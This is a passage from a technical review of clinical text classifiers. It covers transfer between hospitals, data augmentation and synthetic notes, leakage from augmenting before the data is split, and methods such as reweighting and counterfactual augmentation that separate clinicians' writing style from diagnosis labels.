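| Fine-tuned BERT, medical text | 0.97 | 0.98 | 94% | 97% |

The boosted trees were the only classifier to lose accuracy at Banbury. The other three improved, so the Banbury entries were probably easier, and the trees' small drop may understate how much they lost in transfer. BERT may have done better than the trees because pretraining had already exposed it to many medical terms and their synonyms, whereas the trees had only the fragments in the Oxford entries.

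This result may not extend to full notes. The entries are only a few words long, which leaves little room for templates or an author's style, and the ten most common ones account for 41% of Oxford prescriptions. The hospitals also serve the same county. The study therefore tests how well a classifier handles unfamiliar wording, but gives little information about whether a fine-tuned model would learn more stylistic cues than a linear one.

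Two other studies compare models of different sizes on outside data, but neither reports outside results for a word-based model. *Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers* (2026) classified messages from patients taking HIV drugs and found that larger fine-tuned models generally did better on external data. *Model selection meets clinical semantics* (2025) assigned diagnosis codes at its development hospital and, without retraining, at a second one, and found that large language models outperformed BERT and two older neural networks.

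In studies that tested a single model, both simple and complex models performed worse on text from new sources. *Clinical Intent Extraction* (2026) trained logistic regression on TF-IDF features from four collections of clinical text and tested it on a fifth. Accuracy was 7 to 9 percentage points lower than when the training and test passages came from the same mix of collections. The Melbourne classifier, built on word counts and small decision trees, made errors at Latrobe because the wording there was different. In *Application of the Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers Model* (2025), the F1 of a fine-tuned BERT model that coded injuries fell from 0.84 to 0.68 at a second trauma centre, a larger drop than for either of the simpler models.

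The evidence does not support the claim that simple models transfer better, and the Oxford comparison suggests the opposite. But that is one study of very short texts. A better test would run a linear model and a fine-tuned one on full notes from two hospitals, with a same-hospital benchmark for each. The size of the final classifier may not be the deciding factor. The successor to the Melbourne system, described in *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes*, uses logistic regression and maintained its accuracy at Latrobe, but some of its inputs come from a language model.

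### Cues that a person can read

The one certain benefit of a linear model on words is that anyone can read its weights. In the weights published by Sumsion and colleagues, "CHF" has 2.39 and "CHF father" has −1.15, because a father's heart failure is not the patient's. But the weights of −0.54 for "[] CHF" and +0.52 for "() congestive heart failure" may depend on the layout of a form, since the brackets often come from a questionnaire for new patients. A developer can quickly spot these weights and delete them before sending the classifier to a hospital with different forms.

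Weights are harder to interpret when terms overlap. "With CHF" has a weight of 1.34 and "with congestive heart failure" has a weight of −0.60, although they mean the same thing. Sumsion and colleagues suggest that the terms are so closely correlated that the model can offset one against another. A reader who looked at the −0.60 alone would conclude that the phrase is evidence against heart failure.

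Some simplifications lose this benefit. A random forest on frozen embeddings may be small, but its inputs are hundreds of numbers with no individual meaning. The Melbourne classifier's inputs are readable words, but its decision trees combine them in so many ways that Rozova and colleagues needed a separate attribution method to explain its predictions. It showed, for instance, that "onset" counted against self-harm in the note about "aloe pain killers", because the word is common in ordinary triage notes.

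A readable list of terms also lets a receiving hospital check the classifier without labelling any notes. It can count how often each term occurs in its own notes, as the Melbourne team did at Latrobe, and look for local words such as "panadol". The slang step already turns "diaz" into "diazepam", so one more entry could turn "panadol" into "paracetamol" without retraining the classifier. The change might find more overdoses or add false alarms from ordinary complaints. A few hundred labelled notes that mention the drug would give a first idea of which effect is larger.

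## Data augmentation with paraphrased and synthetic notes

Data augmentation adds altered copies of labelled notes, or new notes that a program writes, to the training set. Each copy inherits its original's label, so a hospital with 500 labelled notes can produce 8,000 more without any further annotation. The copies can reduce small-sample overfitting, since a word that happens to occur in three positive notes will be missing from some of their copies. They can help at a receiving hospital only if they contain something that the development hospital's notes lack.

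### Eight methods on one sentence

Suppose a classifier flags notes that report chest pain, and a training note labelled negative reads "Short of breath since Monday, no chest pain". The table shows what each method might produce.

| Method | What the program does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | Replaces random words with synonyms | Short of breath since Monday, no chest ache |
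| Random insertion | Inserts a synonym of a random word at a random place | Short of ache breath since Monday, no chest pain |
| Random swap | Exchanges two random words | No of breath since Monday, short chest pain |
| Random deletion | Drops each word with a small probability | Short of breath since Monday, chest pain |
| Punctuation insertion | Inserts punctuation marks at random places | Short of ; breath since Monday, no ? chest pain |
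| Back-translation | Translates the note into another language and back | Shortness of breath since Monday, without pain in the chest |
| Paraphrase | Asks a language model to reword the note | Patient reports dyspnoea since Monday and denies chest pain |
| Generation from a label | Asks a language model for a new note with the label "no chest pain" | Cough and fever for two days. Denies chest pain |

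*EDA* (Wei and Zou, 2019), short for "easy data augmentation", makes each copy of a sentence by randomly choosing synonym replacement, random insertion, random swap or random deletion. The first three are applied n = αl times to a sentence of l words, where α is a small share such as 0.05, while deletion drops each word with probability α. *AEDA* (Karimi, Rossi and Prati, 2021) inserts only punctuation, because deleting words can remove information and mislead the network. It gave better results than EDA on all five datasets tested.

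Oversampling repeats positive notes unchanged, whereas SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique) works on the numbers that represent notes. It takes a positive note, finds its nearest positive neighbours and creates a new point on the line to one of them:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + u\,(x_k - x_i)$$

Here x_i and x_k are the lists of TF-IDF values for the note and its neighbour, and u is a random number between 0 and 1. If "diazepam" has the value 5.3 in the note and 0 in the neighbour, and u is 0.4, its value in the new point is 3.2. That value corresponds to 0.6 mentions of diazepam, which no real note could contain.

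### Copies that contradict their labels

The random swap and deletion in the table both turn "no chest pain" into a report of chest pain, but the altered copies keep the negative label. A classifier trained on them learns that a note reporting chest pain can be negative.

For 500 training examples, Wei and Zou recommend an α of 0.05 and 16 copies of each example. Deletion is one of four operations, so "no" disappears from about 1.25% of copies, and about 18% of notes would get at least one such copy. Swaps do more damage in a sentence this short, because swapping 5 of the 28 possible pairs of words moves "no" away from "chest pain". For a classifier that uses only single words, a swap leaves the TF-IDF values unchanged and the copy is a duplicate, but a BERT-type model uses word order and learns from the reversed meaning.

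Synonym replacement skips very common words, which usually include "no", so it tends to leave negation unchanged. But a general dictionary supplies synonyms without regard to medical context. WordNet, which Wei and Zou used, lists "bureau" as a synonym of "chest", in the sense of a chest of drawers.

Wei and Zou tested whether their edits preserve labels by training a network to classify sentences as pros or cons and plotting its internal representations of the original and edited sentences. The edited sentences lay close to their originals. This is weak evidence that the edits preserve labels in clinical notes, because a network that ignores "no" would also place "no chest pain" and "chest pain" close together.

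### What word edits add

Wei and Zou tested EDA on five tasks, such as judging the sentiment of reviews, with two kinds of neural network. With EDA, average accuracy rose from 76.9% to 79.9% with 500 training examples and from 87.8% to 88.6% with the full datasets. Training on half of the data with EDA gave about the same accuracy as training on all of it without EDA.

These networks started with far less information about language than current models do. Wei and Zou expected little benefit for pretrained models such as BERT, and cited a study that found negligible improvement with an earlier pretrained model. Pretraining has already exposed such models to many synonyms, so word edits are now mainly relevant to simple classifiers trained on small samples.

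Oversampling positive notes raises a classifier's predicted risks, which developers can mistake for an improvement. If 1.5% of notes are positive and oversampling raises the share to 50%, the odds of a positive label rise by a factor of about 66. In logistic regression, this mostly raises the intercept, by about 4.2, so a note with a true risk of 5% gets a predicted risk of 78%. Recall and F1 at a threshold of 0.5 may improve a lot, but the ranking of the notes barely changes, so lowering the original classifier's threshold would achieve much the same. The predicted risks are also badly wrong unless the developer subtracts the 4.2 from the intercept.

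### Copies on both sides of the split

Augmenting notes before splitting the data causes the same leak as oversampling at that stage, because versions of one note land in both the training set and the test set. *Common pitfalls*, a help page for the tidymodels family of statistical software packages, explains that SMOTE leaks in the same way, because an artificial point can land in the training fold while the real notes it came from land in the test fold.

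*Clinical Domain Classification from Medical Transcriptions* (Pottipati and Polamreddy, 2026) reports a result that looks too good. The study sorted 5,013 sample reports from the public website MTSamples into 40 medical specialties. No model trained on the original data had an F1 above 0.20. After the classes were balanced by synonym replacement, the best F1 was 0.77, and after SMOTE, BERT reached 0.996.

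Pottipati and Polamreddy describe balancing the dataset before training and evaluating the models, but they don't say how they split the reports into training and test sets, so it is unclear whether they balanced before splitting. If they did, leakage could explain most of the gain. They used synonym replacement to expand every specialty to 1,500 reports, so the smallest specialty, which had six, ended up with about 250 versions of each. A random split would put versions of all six in both the training and test sets.

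They report that SMOTE brought all classes to approximately the same size. If that size was 1,105, the size of the largest class, the balanced dataset had about 44,200 items, of which only 5,013 were real. A test set drawn from it would be almost nine tenths artificial. They also don't explain which numbers SMOTE interpolated for BERT, which takes text as input.

*CLiGNet*, another study of MTSamples, found that earlier work on this dataset had applied SMOTE before splitting the data. On a version of the task without leakage, no method had a macro-F1 above 0.30. Pottipati and Polamreddy may not have made the same mistake, but their score of 0.996 is not evidence that SMOTE works, because they don't describe how they split the data.

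The remedy is to split the notes by patient first, then augment only the training part, repeating the augmentation within each fold of a cross-validation. The test notes should all be real. If a language model generates the synthetic notes, any real notes in its prompt must come from the training part.

### Rewriting notes with a language model

A language model can reword a whole note fluently but lose information. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) used three open models with seven or eight billion parameters to rewrite 4.6 million MIMIC notes. They then trained and tested classifiers on rewritten notes and compared the scores with those of classifiers trained and tested on the originals.

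Scores were about the same for predicting death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and the patient's billing group. For diagnosis coding, with 8,000 possible codes, micro-F1 (which pools the decisions about all codes) was 4% to 10% lower. A note usually contains many signs of a patient's general condition, so a rewrite can drop several without harm, but a single phrase may be the only evidence for a code.

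Liu and colleagues checked a sample of rewrites by breaking notes into individual facts. For notes longer than 2,000 words, Llama 3.1's rewrites kept only 31% of the original facts. Rewriting in chunks of about 150 words raised this to 79%, but the share of rewritten statements supported by the original fell from 90% to 87% because the model no longer had the full context. The errors included misreading blood pressure values as breathing rates and inventing names and dates.

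Liu and colleagues added rewritten notes to the original training notes for diagnosis coding and tested the classifier on real notes. Micro-F1 rose only from 0.564 to 0.570. For 391 rare codes that each appeared just ten times in the data, it rose from 0.036 to 0.104, a large relative gain, but the classifier still misses or wrongly assigns most rare codes.

Cho and colleagues tried to stop the rewriting model from changing the medical content. A small language model trained to recognise medical terms first marks them in the note. The prompt then tells a larger model to keep the marked terms and reword the rest. Suppose the small model marks a share r of the critical terms, the larger model still changes a share ε of the marked ones, and it would change a share p of them without guidance. Then the expected share of critical terms that change is at most

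$$r\varepsilon + (1-r)\,p$$

With r = 0.8, ε = 0.1 and p = 0.49, this is 0.18. Marking therefore helps even if the small model misses some terms, as long as the larger model changes marked terms less often than it otherwise would.

Paraphrasing 300 MIMIC-III notes with a plain instruction not to change medical information removed 49% of the medical terms, compared with 21% for the guided method. Some of the removed terms were only replaced by synonyms, and when terms were mapped to standard concepts, the losses were 44% and 27%. The same program marked the terms and counted how many remained, which favours the guided method, but that method still retained more terms when Cho and colleagues counted with a different program.

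They then trained a BERT-type model on the original notes and on augmented sets, with five runs each:

| Training notes | Readmission, accuracy | Death in hospital, accuracy | Length of stay, typical error in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.721 | 0.897 | 15.4 |
| With plain paraphrases | 0.736 | 0.916 | 13.6 |
| With guided paraphrases | 0.757 | 0.929 | 13.1 |

The differences in accuracy are about as large as the standard errors, so only the improvement in predicting length of stay is clear. Plain paraphrases produced about four fifths of that improvement despite losing almost half of the medical terms. Accurate rewriting therefore explains only a small part of the gain. The rest may come from varied wording or from having more training examples.

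### Notes written from a label

A language model can also write new notes for a given label. Iglesias, Bello-Orgaz and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity, Diversity, and Privacy*, did this for 94 diagnosis codes used at a psychiatric emergency clinic in Madrid. For each code, they put ten real reports into the prompt and asked for ten new ones. They measured how closely the new reports resembled real ones, how varied the new reports were and whether they copied the examples, but did not test whether the new reports improved a classifier.

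*A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation for Biomedical Research and Applications* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that 56% of the 59 biomedical studies it covered used human assessment to evaluate synthetic data. A clinician can judge whether a note looks real, but not whether a classifier will learn anything new from it.

Cox, Lin and colleagues (2026), the Duke University Hospital group that classified cleft operations, tested synthetic notes more directly in *Linguistic Fidelity and Classification Performance of Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4o write operative notes for three procedures, with real notes as examples. They then trained logistic regression on ClinicalBERT embeddings to recognise each procedure and tested it on real notes from other patients. To imitate a shortage, they kept all the negative training notes but only 10% or 5% of the real positive ones. The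 table shows ROC AUC without and with synthetic notes, averaged over ten splits.

| Real positive notes in training | Synthetic notes per real positive note | Cleft lip repair | Cleft palate repair | Bone graft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0.981 → 0.977 | 0.970 → 0.971 | 0.991 → 0.990 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.952 → 0.948 | 0.945 → 0.956 | 0.989 → 0.985 |
| 5% | 10 | 0.915 → 0.929 | 0.935 → 0.949 | 0.983 → 0.986 |

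Synthetic notes made no useful difference when all the real notes were available. With 10% of the real notes, scores rose for one procedure and fell slightly for the other two. With 5%, which left only two to four real positive notes, scores rose for all three procedures, but by less than they varied between splits. The standard deviation of the scores also fell from 0.056 to 0.033 for cleft lip repair, but barely changed for the other two.

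Even these gains may be slightly overstated. Cox and colleagues don't say whether they limited the examples in the prompt to training notes, so the GPT-4o prompts may have included real notes that the classifier was not supposed to have, or even notes from the test set.

Synthetic notes are harder to generate when the label isn't visible in the text. In *Natural language processing for suicidal behavior detection in short Spanish clinical notes*, Villagomez-Garcia, Martínez-Miranda and Rodríguez-González (2026) had 374 short records of patients' answers at a first interview, only 11 of them from patients without suicidal behaviour. They used language models to triple the data with EDA operations, added back-translations through nine languages, and had GPT-4o write about 7,000 more records. They kept all the augmented data out of the test folds.

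A support vector machine, which looks for the widest margin between classes, had a macro-F1 of 0.49 when trained on the original records alone. Always predicting "suicidal behaviour" gives the same score if the 11 negatives are spread evenly over the folds. With all the augmentation, the final score was 0.53. In that test, the researchers used the 11 real negatives only for evaluation, and the classifier recognised one of them on average. An earlier run had scored 0.67, but with so few negatives, one or two records can account for such a difference. When the task was to distinguish suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts, a Spanish BERT model scored 0.36 with and without augmentation.

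Villagomez-Garcia and colleagues asked five psychologists to label a sample of the records and found that most of the synthetic ones seemed to match their intended label. But the psychologists labelled only 25% of the real records correctly, so their agreement is weak evidence that the synthetic labels are right. If specialists can't recognise a suicide plan from such answers, a language model asked to write answers that suggest one will probably rely on a stereotype.

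A few years ago, generated notes also needed their labels corrected. In *Improving Clinical NLP Performance through Language Model-Generated Synthetic Clinical Data*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) generated text with Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which are now very old, and relabelled it with a separate model fine-tuned on real labelled examples. Without relabelling, training on synthetic data alone greatly reduced performance on three benchmark tasks.

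After correction, synthetic notes based on 200 labelled notes were about as useful as 1,243 real labelled notes for grading inflammation of the oesophagus in cancer patients. Adding synthetic notes to all the real labelled notes gave the best results, but adding real notes with machine-made labels worked about as well. A hospital usually has plenty of unlabelled notes, so labelling those with a model may be simpler than generating new ones.

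### Repeating the same notes as a control

Most of these comparisons leave out a control that repeats the real notes until the training set is as large as the augmented one. Repetition adds no information, but it can change a model. For a fine-tuned language model, showing each note twice amounts to training for twice as many epochs. Boosted trees usually require a minimum number of examples in each branch, so exact copies can let them split further.

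*An Evaluation of Pretrained Generative Models for Augmenting Small Health Data* (2026) compared synthetic records with resampled real ones, but for tables of patient data, not text. The researchers cut 13 large health datasets to 50 or 350 records and enlarged them with seven generators, three of which were language models. They tested the resulting classifiers on 10,000 other records from each dataset. For TabPFN, a network pretrained to classify small tables, sampling the real records with replacement did as well as the best generator, with differences in ROC AUC below 0.006.

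However, the best augmentation raised TabPFN's ROC AUC by only 0.009 with 50 records and 0.001 with 350, and neither gain was statistically significant. Data generated by a language model raised the ROC AUC of boosted trees by 0.076 with 50 records and 0.008 with 350, but the researchers ran the repetition control only for TabPFN. Repetition can therefore match generated data for TabPFN, but whether it can for other models is an open question.

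None of the studies of clinical text above compared augmentation with simply repeating the original notes. This matters most for rare diagnosis codes, because adding a rewritten version of every note doubles the number of training examples for each code, and repetition alone might have produced part of the gain.

### Copies keep the hospital's style

Copying notes does not weaken a hospital-specific cue. In the example of the mental health nurse, the odds of self-harm were 78 times as high in notes with the opening phrase. If a developer makes nine copies of every self-harm note, the self-harm notes with and without the phrase both become ten times as numerous, so the odds ratio is still 78. Paraphrasing also preserves the link between wording and label. If a language model turns "Thank you for involving us" into "We appreciate the referral", the new phrase still appears mostly in self-harm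 notes. To break the link, a developer would have to rewrite notes in other authors' styles, regardless of how the notes are labelled.

Generated notes pick up local habits from their examples. A senior surgeon who read 30 of the synthetic cleft notes found that they seemed to reflect the dictation style of the surgeon whose notes were used as examples, especially in the amount of anatomical detail. Another surgeon might write only that the patient had a cleft lip. Adding more such notes trains a classifier further on one surgeon's style.

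The best reason to expect some benefit at other hospitals is that a language model can introduce words that local staff rarely use. It could replace "paracetamol" with "panadol" in a Melbourne note, or "overdose" with "OD", and a classifier trained on the result might miss fewer cases at Latrobe. This would help with unfamiliar wording but would not stop the classifier from relying on spurious cues.

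Six of the clinical studies above trained a classifier on augmented or synthetic text, but none tested it on notes from a second hospital. A seventh study, *Context-Aware Sentence Classification of Radiology Reports Using Synthetic Data* (Kikuchi, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2026), used outside hospitals but had no development hospital. It trained models entirely on Japanese radiology reports written by GPT-4.1. The prompts randomly varied the radiologist's experience, the reporting style, the disease and other attributes. The models sorted sentences into background, positive findings, negative findings and continuations of the previous sentence.

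Kikuchi and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic radiology reports from GPT-4.1. The models' accuracy was 0.94 to 0.95 on 100 synthetic reports and 0.78 to 0.81 on 280 real reports from seven institutions. When the models marked a sentence as a positive finding, they were nearly always right in both tests, and the best model's precision was 0.96 on the synthetic reports and 0.95 on the real ones. But the models found only 70% to 73% of the positive findings in the real reports, compared with 90% to 96% in the synthetic ones. Positive findings made up 43% of the real sentences and 22% of the synthetic ones, so GPT-4.1's reports did not match what radiologists usually write about. The study did not include a classifier trained on one hospital's real reports, so it is unknown whether training on synthetic reports in many styles transfers better than training on real reports in one style.

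## Separating writing style from diagnosis: reweighting, invariance penalties and counterfactual notes

Paraphrased and synthetic notes leave a clinician's writing habits linked to the diagnoses that clinician usually makes. Developers can target this link directly by changing how much each note counts in training, penalising a model that treats authors differently, adding notes as another clinician would have written them, or removing stylistic features from inside the model. Most of these methods need a record of who wrote each note, or at least of the ward or hospital it came from.

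### Giving unusual notes more weight

Suppose clinicians A and B wrote a hospital's 100 labelled notes, half of them positive. A wrote 40 of the 50 positive notes and 10 of the 50 negative ones, and B wrote the rest. A's turns of phrase then go with a positive label four times out of five. Reweighting multiplies each note's contribution to the training loss by

$$w = \frac{P(\text{label}) \times P(\text{author})}{P(\text{label},\ \text{author})}$$

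The numerator is how often the author and label would occur together if they were unrelated, and the denominator is how often they actually do.

| Author and label | Notes | Weight | Notes × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 40 | 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625 | 25 |
| A, negative | 10 | 0.25 / 0.10 = 2.5 | 25 |
| B, positive | 10 | 0.25 / 0.10 = 2.5 | 25 |
| B, negative | 40 | 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625 | 25 |

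After weighting, half of each author's notes are positive, so A's style carries no information about the label.

The drawback is that training now relies heavily on the 20 unusual notes. A common measure of the information in a weighted sample is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here gives 64 notes instead of 100. If A had written 49 of the positive notes and one of the negative ones, the weights would be 0.51 and 25, and the measure would give about eight notes. Two notes would make up half of the weighted training set, and any word that happened to appear in them would look important. If A had written every positive note and no negative one, reweighting would be impossible, because there would be no unusual notes to weight.

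Feder and colleagues express this as a bound. With probability 1 − δ, a classifier's error on notes in which author and label are unrelated is at most its weighted training error plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{d_{\max}\ln(1/\delta)}{N}$$

N is the number of training notes, d is the average squared weight and d_max is the largest weight. When A's share of the positive notes rises from 40 to 49, d rises from 1.6 to 12.8, so keeping the first term at the same size takes about eight times as many notes. (The paper prints the ratio inside d the other way up, apparently a slip. That version gives 1.4 and 1.9, which would make a strong link look almost harmless.)

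In the example of the mental health nurse, who wrote 120 of 150 self-harm notes, each of those 120 notes gets a weight of 0.075 and each of the other 30 gets 4.7. The stock opening phrase loses its predictive value, but the 150 self-harm notes now have an effective sample size of about 34.

Reweighting also does little for a model that has memorised its training notes. The loss on each note is already close to zero, so multiplying it by 2.5 barely changes it, and a fine-tuned language model needs early stopping or some other constraint as well. Reweighting removes the incentive to rely on A's phrases, but it covers only the authors in the training set, so the classifier doesn't learn how a clinician at another hospital writes.

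### Penalising differences between authors

Another option is to add a penalty to the training loss that grows when the model handles different authors' notes differently. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two groups' average representations, usually computed after a transformation so that it also reflects differences in spread and shape. Penalizing MMD pushes the model to represent A's and B's notes similarly.

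Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims to learn a representation for which the same final classifier is best for every author. The practical version penalises the model if multiplying all its scores by a constant would reduce the loss on any one author's notes.

GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. If each group is a combination of author and label, the 30 self-harm notes by other nurses would get the most weight, because a classifier that relies on the mental health nurse's phrase misses them.

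An MMD penalty can do harm if it doesn't account for the labels. Four fifths of A's notes are positive but only one fifth of B's are, so their average representations should differ, and forcing them to match would erase real signs of disease. Developers therefore compare notes with the same label or combine the penalty with reweighting.

Feder and colleagues point out that the theory behind such penalties usually assumes unlimited data, and that later studies found many of the penalties fail to make a model's representation independent of the author. The size of the distance also predicts the loss of accuracy poorly, as it did in the comparison of medical specialties. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* found that the MMD between two hospitals' data correlated only weakly with the drop in AUC when a model moved from one to the other.

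### Backdoor adjustment for pooled notes

The same problem arises when a developer pools notes from two hospitals. If one hospital supplied most of the positive notes, its house style becomes a sign of a positive label. In *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023), Ding, Sheng and colleagues tested a remedy from causal inference. They used 4,405 social-history sections, 2,528 from chronic pain patients at the University of Washington in Seattle and 1,877 from MIMIC-III in Boston. Annotators found drug abuse in 41% of the Seattle notes and 20% of the Boston ones, a difference that probably reflects how the researchers chose the notes.

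Backdoor adjustment adds the source of each note to the classifier's inputs during training and averages over the sources at prediction:

$$P(\text{label}\mid\text{text})=\sum_{s}P(\text{label}\mid\text{text},s)\,P(s)$$

Here s is the source and P(s) is its share of the training notes. Suppose the text of a note gives log-odds of −0.5, and the classifier has learned to add 0.7 for Seattle and subtract 0.7 for Boston. The predicted probability is then 0.55 for Seattle and 0.23 for Boston. If each hospital supplied half of the training notes, the adjusted prediction is the average of the two, 0.39, whichever hospital the note came from.

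The averaging does not change the order of the notes, since a higher text score raises both probabilities. PR AUC depends only on the order, so any gain in it must come from the training step. During training, the source input accounts for the difference in label frequency between the hospitals, which leaves less for house style to explain. Ding and colleagues strengthened this effect by coding the source as 10 instead of 1. With a ridge penalty, a source input coded as 1 and a template phrase that occurs in every Seattle note and no Boston note would share the effect equally. With the source coded as 10, the phrase keeps about 1% of it.

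Ding and colleagues drew training sets of 2,000 notes in which half of the Seattle notes and a fifth of the Boston notes were positive. They drew test sets of 500 notes and varied how common positives were at each hospital, which gave 1,287 combinations with five random draws each. One set of classifiers used the presence or absence of each word, and the other used the output of Sentence-BERT, a small model that turns a text into a list of numbers.

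When the test sets contained more Boston positives than the training sets, adjustment raised PR AUC by 0.02 to 0.04 for the word-based classifier and by up to 0.06 for the Sentence-BERT one. When they contained more Seattle positives, adjustment lowered it by 0.01 to 0.02 for both, probably because Seattle's style was already a sign of drug abuse in training and the extra positives made that sign more reliable for a classifier that used it. Developers rarely know in advance which way the label frequencies will move, and adjustment lowers PR AUC less when it is unnecessary than it raises it when it is needed.

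The largest shifts in the experiment are extreme. Positives are 2.5 times as common in Seattle as in Boston in the training set, but up to ten times as common in Boston at test time. Under smaller shifts, the two versions differ little.

Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* and added Llama 2. They fitted a line to PR AUC against the logarithm of the ratio of positive rates at the two sources, so a slope of 0 means the shift has no effect. When a fifth of all notes were positive, adjustment reduced the size of Sentence-BERT's slope from 0.035 to 0.005. Without adjustment, Llama 2's slopes were about half the size of Sentence-BERT's but only slightly smaller than those of simple word features (0.013 against 0.016 in one setting). Pretraining on a large amount of text therefore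 gave little protection by itself.

Neither study tested the method on a third hospital that had supplied no training notes, so the results cover changes in label frequency at known hospitals but not unfamiliar writing. The method also works within one hospital, with the clinical service or the author as the source. The same group had earlier used it to detect discussions of patients' goals of care in notes from different services at one institution, where it reduced the bias.

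### Estimating what another clinician would have written

Counterfactual augmentation fills in the missing combinations of author and label. Feder and colleagues, who presented the method at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023, estimate how a patient's discharge summary would have looked if someone else had written it. Their reasoning comes from difference-in-differences, a method economists use to estimate a policy's effect by comparing changes over time in two similar groups.

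Suppose Dr Lee wrote both the last progress note (a note on a patient's state during the stay) and the discharge summary for Mr Hall. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Find a patient with the same label, similar drugs and similar laboratory results whose last progress note is also by Dr Lee, but whose discharge summary is by someone else. Say this is Ms Ortiz, and Dr Novak wrote her summary.
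2. Convert all the notes to lists of numbers with a language model, and subtract Ms Ortiz's progress note from her discharge summary. The difference represents what happens to the record when Dr Novak takes over from Dr Lee.
3. Add that difference to Mr Hall's progress note. The result estimates the summary that Dr Novak would have written about him.
4. Train the classifier on the real summary and the estimated one, both with Mr Hall's label.

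If each note were represented by only two numbers, Ms Ortiz's progress note might be (0.3, 0.4) and her summary (0.7, 0.1), a difference of (0.4, −0.3). Adding that difference to Mr Hall's progress note, (0.2, 0.5), gives (0.6, 0.2) as an estimate of the summary Dr Novak would have written for him. This version of the method never produces readable text.

In the ideal case, every patient has a version by every author, and training minimises the average loss over all of them:

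$$\hat R_{\text{aug}}(h)=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\ell\big(h(\hat x_i(c)),\,y_i\big)$$

N is the number of notes, K the number of authors, x̂ᵢ(c) the version of note i by author c, yᵢ the label, h the classifier and ℓ the loss on one note. If author c wrote note i, x̂ᵢ(c) is the real note. In the example with A and B, 100 real notes and 100 estimated ones would give each author 50 positive and 50 negative notes, without any large weights.

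Feder and colleagues prove a bound for this method too. Its sampling term does not contain d, so a strong link between author and label does not increase the number of notes needed. The bound instead has a term for how far the estimated notes are from what the other clinicians would have written. Collecting more notes brings reweighting closer to the right answer, but it does not correct bad estimates.

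In a simulation with eight authors, Feder and colleagues deliberately made the counterfactual estimates inaccurate by moving each example only part of the way to its new author's style. With 600 training examples, augmentation beat reweighting even when examples moved only about a fifth of the way. Reweighting did better than augmentation with these inaccurate estimates once the training set was large enough.

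### What the estimates assume

One assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounding, meaning that among patients with the same recorded data, which clinician a patient sees is unrelated to how any given clinician would have written the note. Feder and colleagues give the example of a clinician who mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the values. A model that learned this clinician's style from the notes alone might insert invented blood pressure readings into everyone else's notes. Matching on recorded vital signs reduces that risk, but if Dr Novak takes the frailest patients and the drugs and laboratory results don't reflect frailty, the estimated summaries will include frailty as if it were part of Dr Novak's style.

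The method also needs overlap, meaning that each kind of patient sometimes sees each kind of clinician. If only the mental health nurse sees self-harm patients, nobody can estimate how a colleague would have described them.

Steps 2 and 3 further assume a constant effect:

$$x_i(c)=x_{i,\text{pre}}+\rho(c,m_i)$$

x_pre is the progress note, m is the recorded data, and ρ is a change that depends only on m and the clinician who writes the summary. The assumption fails if Ms Ortiz had a stroke between her two notes and Mr Hall did not, because the difference would then include the stroke.

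A developer can check part of this without a second hospital. Dr Novak's real summaries of similar patients should resemble the estimated ones, and a statistical test can compare the two sets using notes kept out of training.

The other version of the method uses a language model to rewrite the note in the style of matched notes by the other clinician. Its output is readable, so its mistakes are easier to see. In a demonstration with an invented pneumonia patient, GPT-4 wrote a plainer summary, as a terser doctor might. It called the 58-year-old "a middle-aged man" and left out his history of hypertension. That copy would be harmless for training a pneumonia classifier, but a hypertension classifier would be trained on a positive label with no evidence for it in the note.

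### Results on outside notes

In the main experiment, Feder and colleagues fine-tuned PubMedBERT, a BERT model pretrained on biomedical abstracts, to find the medical conditions mentioned in MIMIC-III notes. The outside test set came from a 2010 competition run by i2b2, an American research programme. Counterfactual augmentation raised precision on that set by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8, averaged over five runs, compared with training the same model on the original notes.

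Reweighting, MMD, IRM and GroupDRO also helped, but less. Plain augmentation, in which a language model wrote more examples, was the only method that improved scores on MIMIC-III, but it was the weakest remedy on the outside notes. A developer choosing by internal test scores would therefore have picked the method that transferred worst. The ranking was the same when the task was to recognise the sections of a note without their headings, with private notes from elsewhere as the outside test.

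Feder and colleagues give the scores on conditions only in a chart, but they report exact figures for a third task, finding remarks that reveal a patient's demographic traits after names and other identifiers are removed. The outside notes for this task came from Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group that does not include Beth Israel Deaconess, the source of MIMIC.

| Training method | F1, MIMIC-III | Precision, outside | Recall, outside | F1, outside |
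|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original notes | 79.3 | 53.3 | 90.1 | 66.9 |
| Plain augmentation | 80.4 | 52.9 | 89.6 | 66.5 |
| Reweighting | 79.9 | 56.8 | 91.4 | 70.0 |
| Reweighting and MMD | 79.8 | 56.2 | 91.5 | 69.6 |
| Counterfactual augmentation | 79.7 | 59.8 | 90.2 | 71.9 |

The original model's F1 fell by 12.4 points on the outside notes. Counterfactual augmentation recovered 5.0 of those points and reweighting recovered 3.1. Adding the MMD penalty to reweighting gave no further gain. Counterfactual augmentation raised precision without changing recall, so a higher threshold would not have produced the same gain. The experiment has no same-hospital benchmark, so it is unknown how much of the remaining loss is recoverable. Reweighting deserves more attention than the paper gives it, since it recovered over three fifths as much F1 as the counterfactual notes with one line of arithmetic per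 note.

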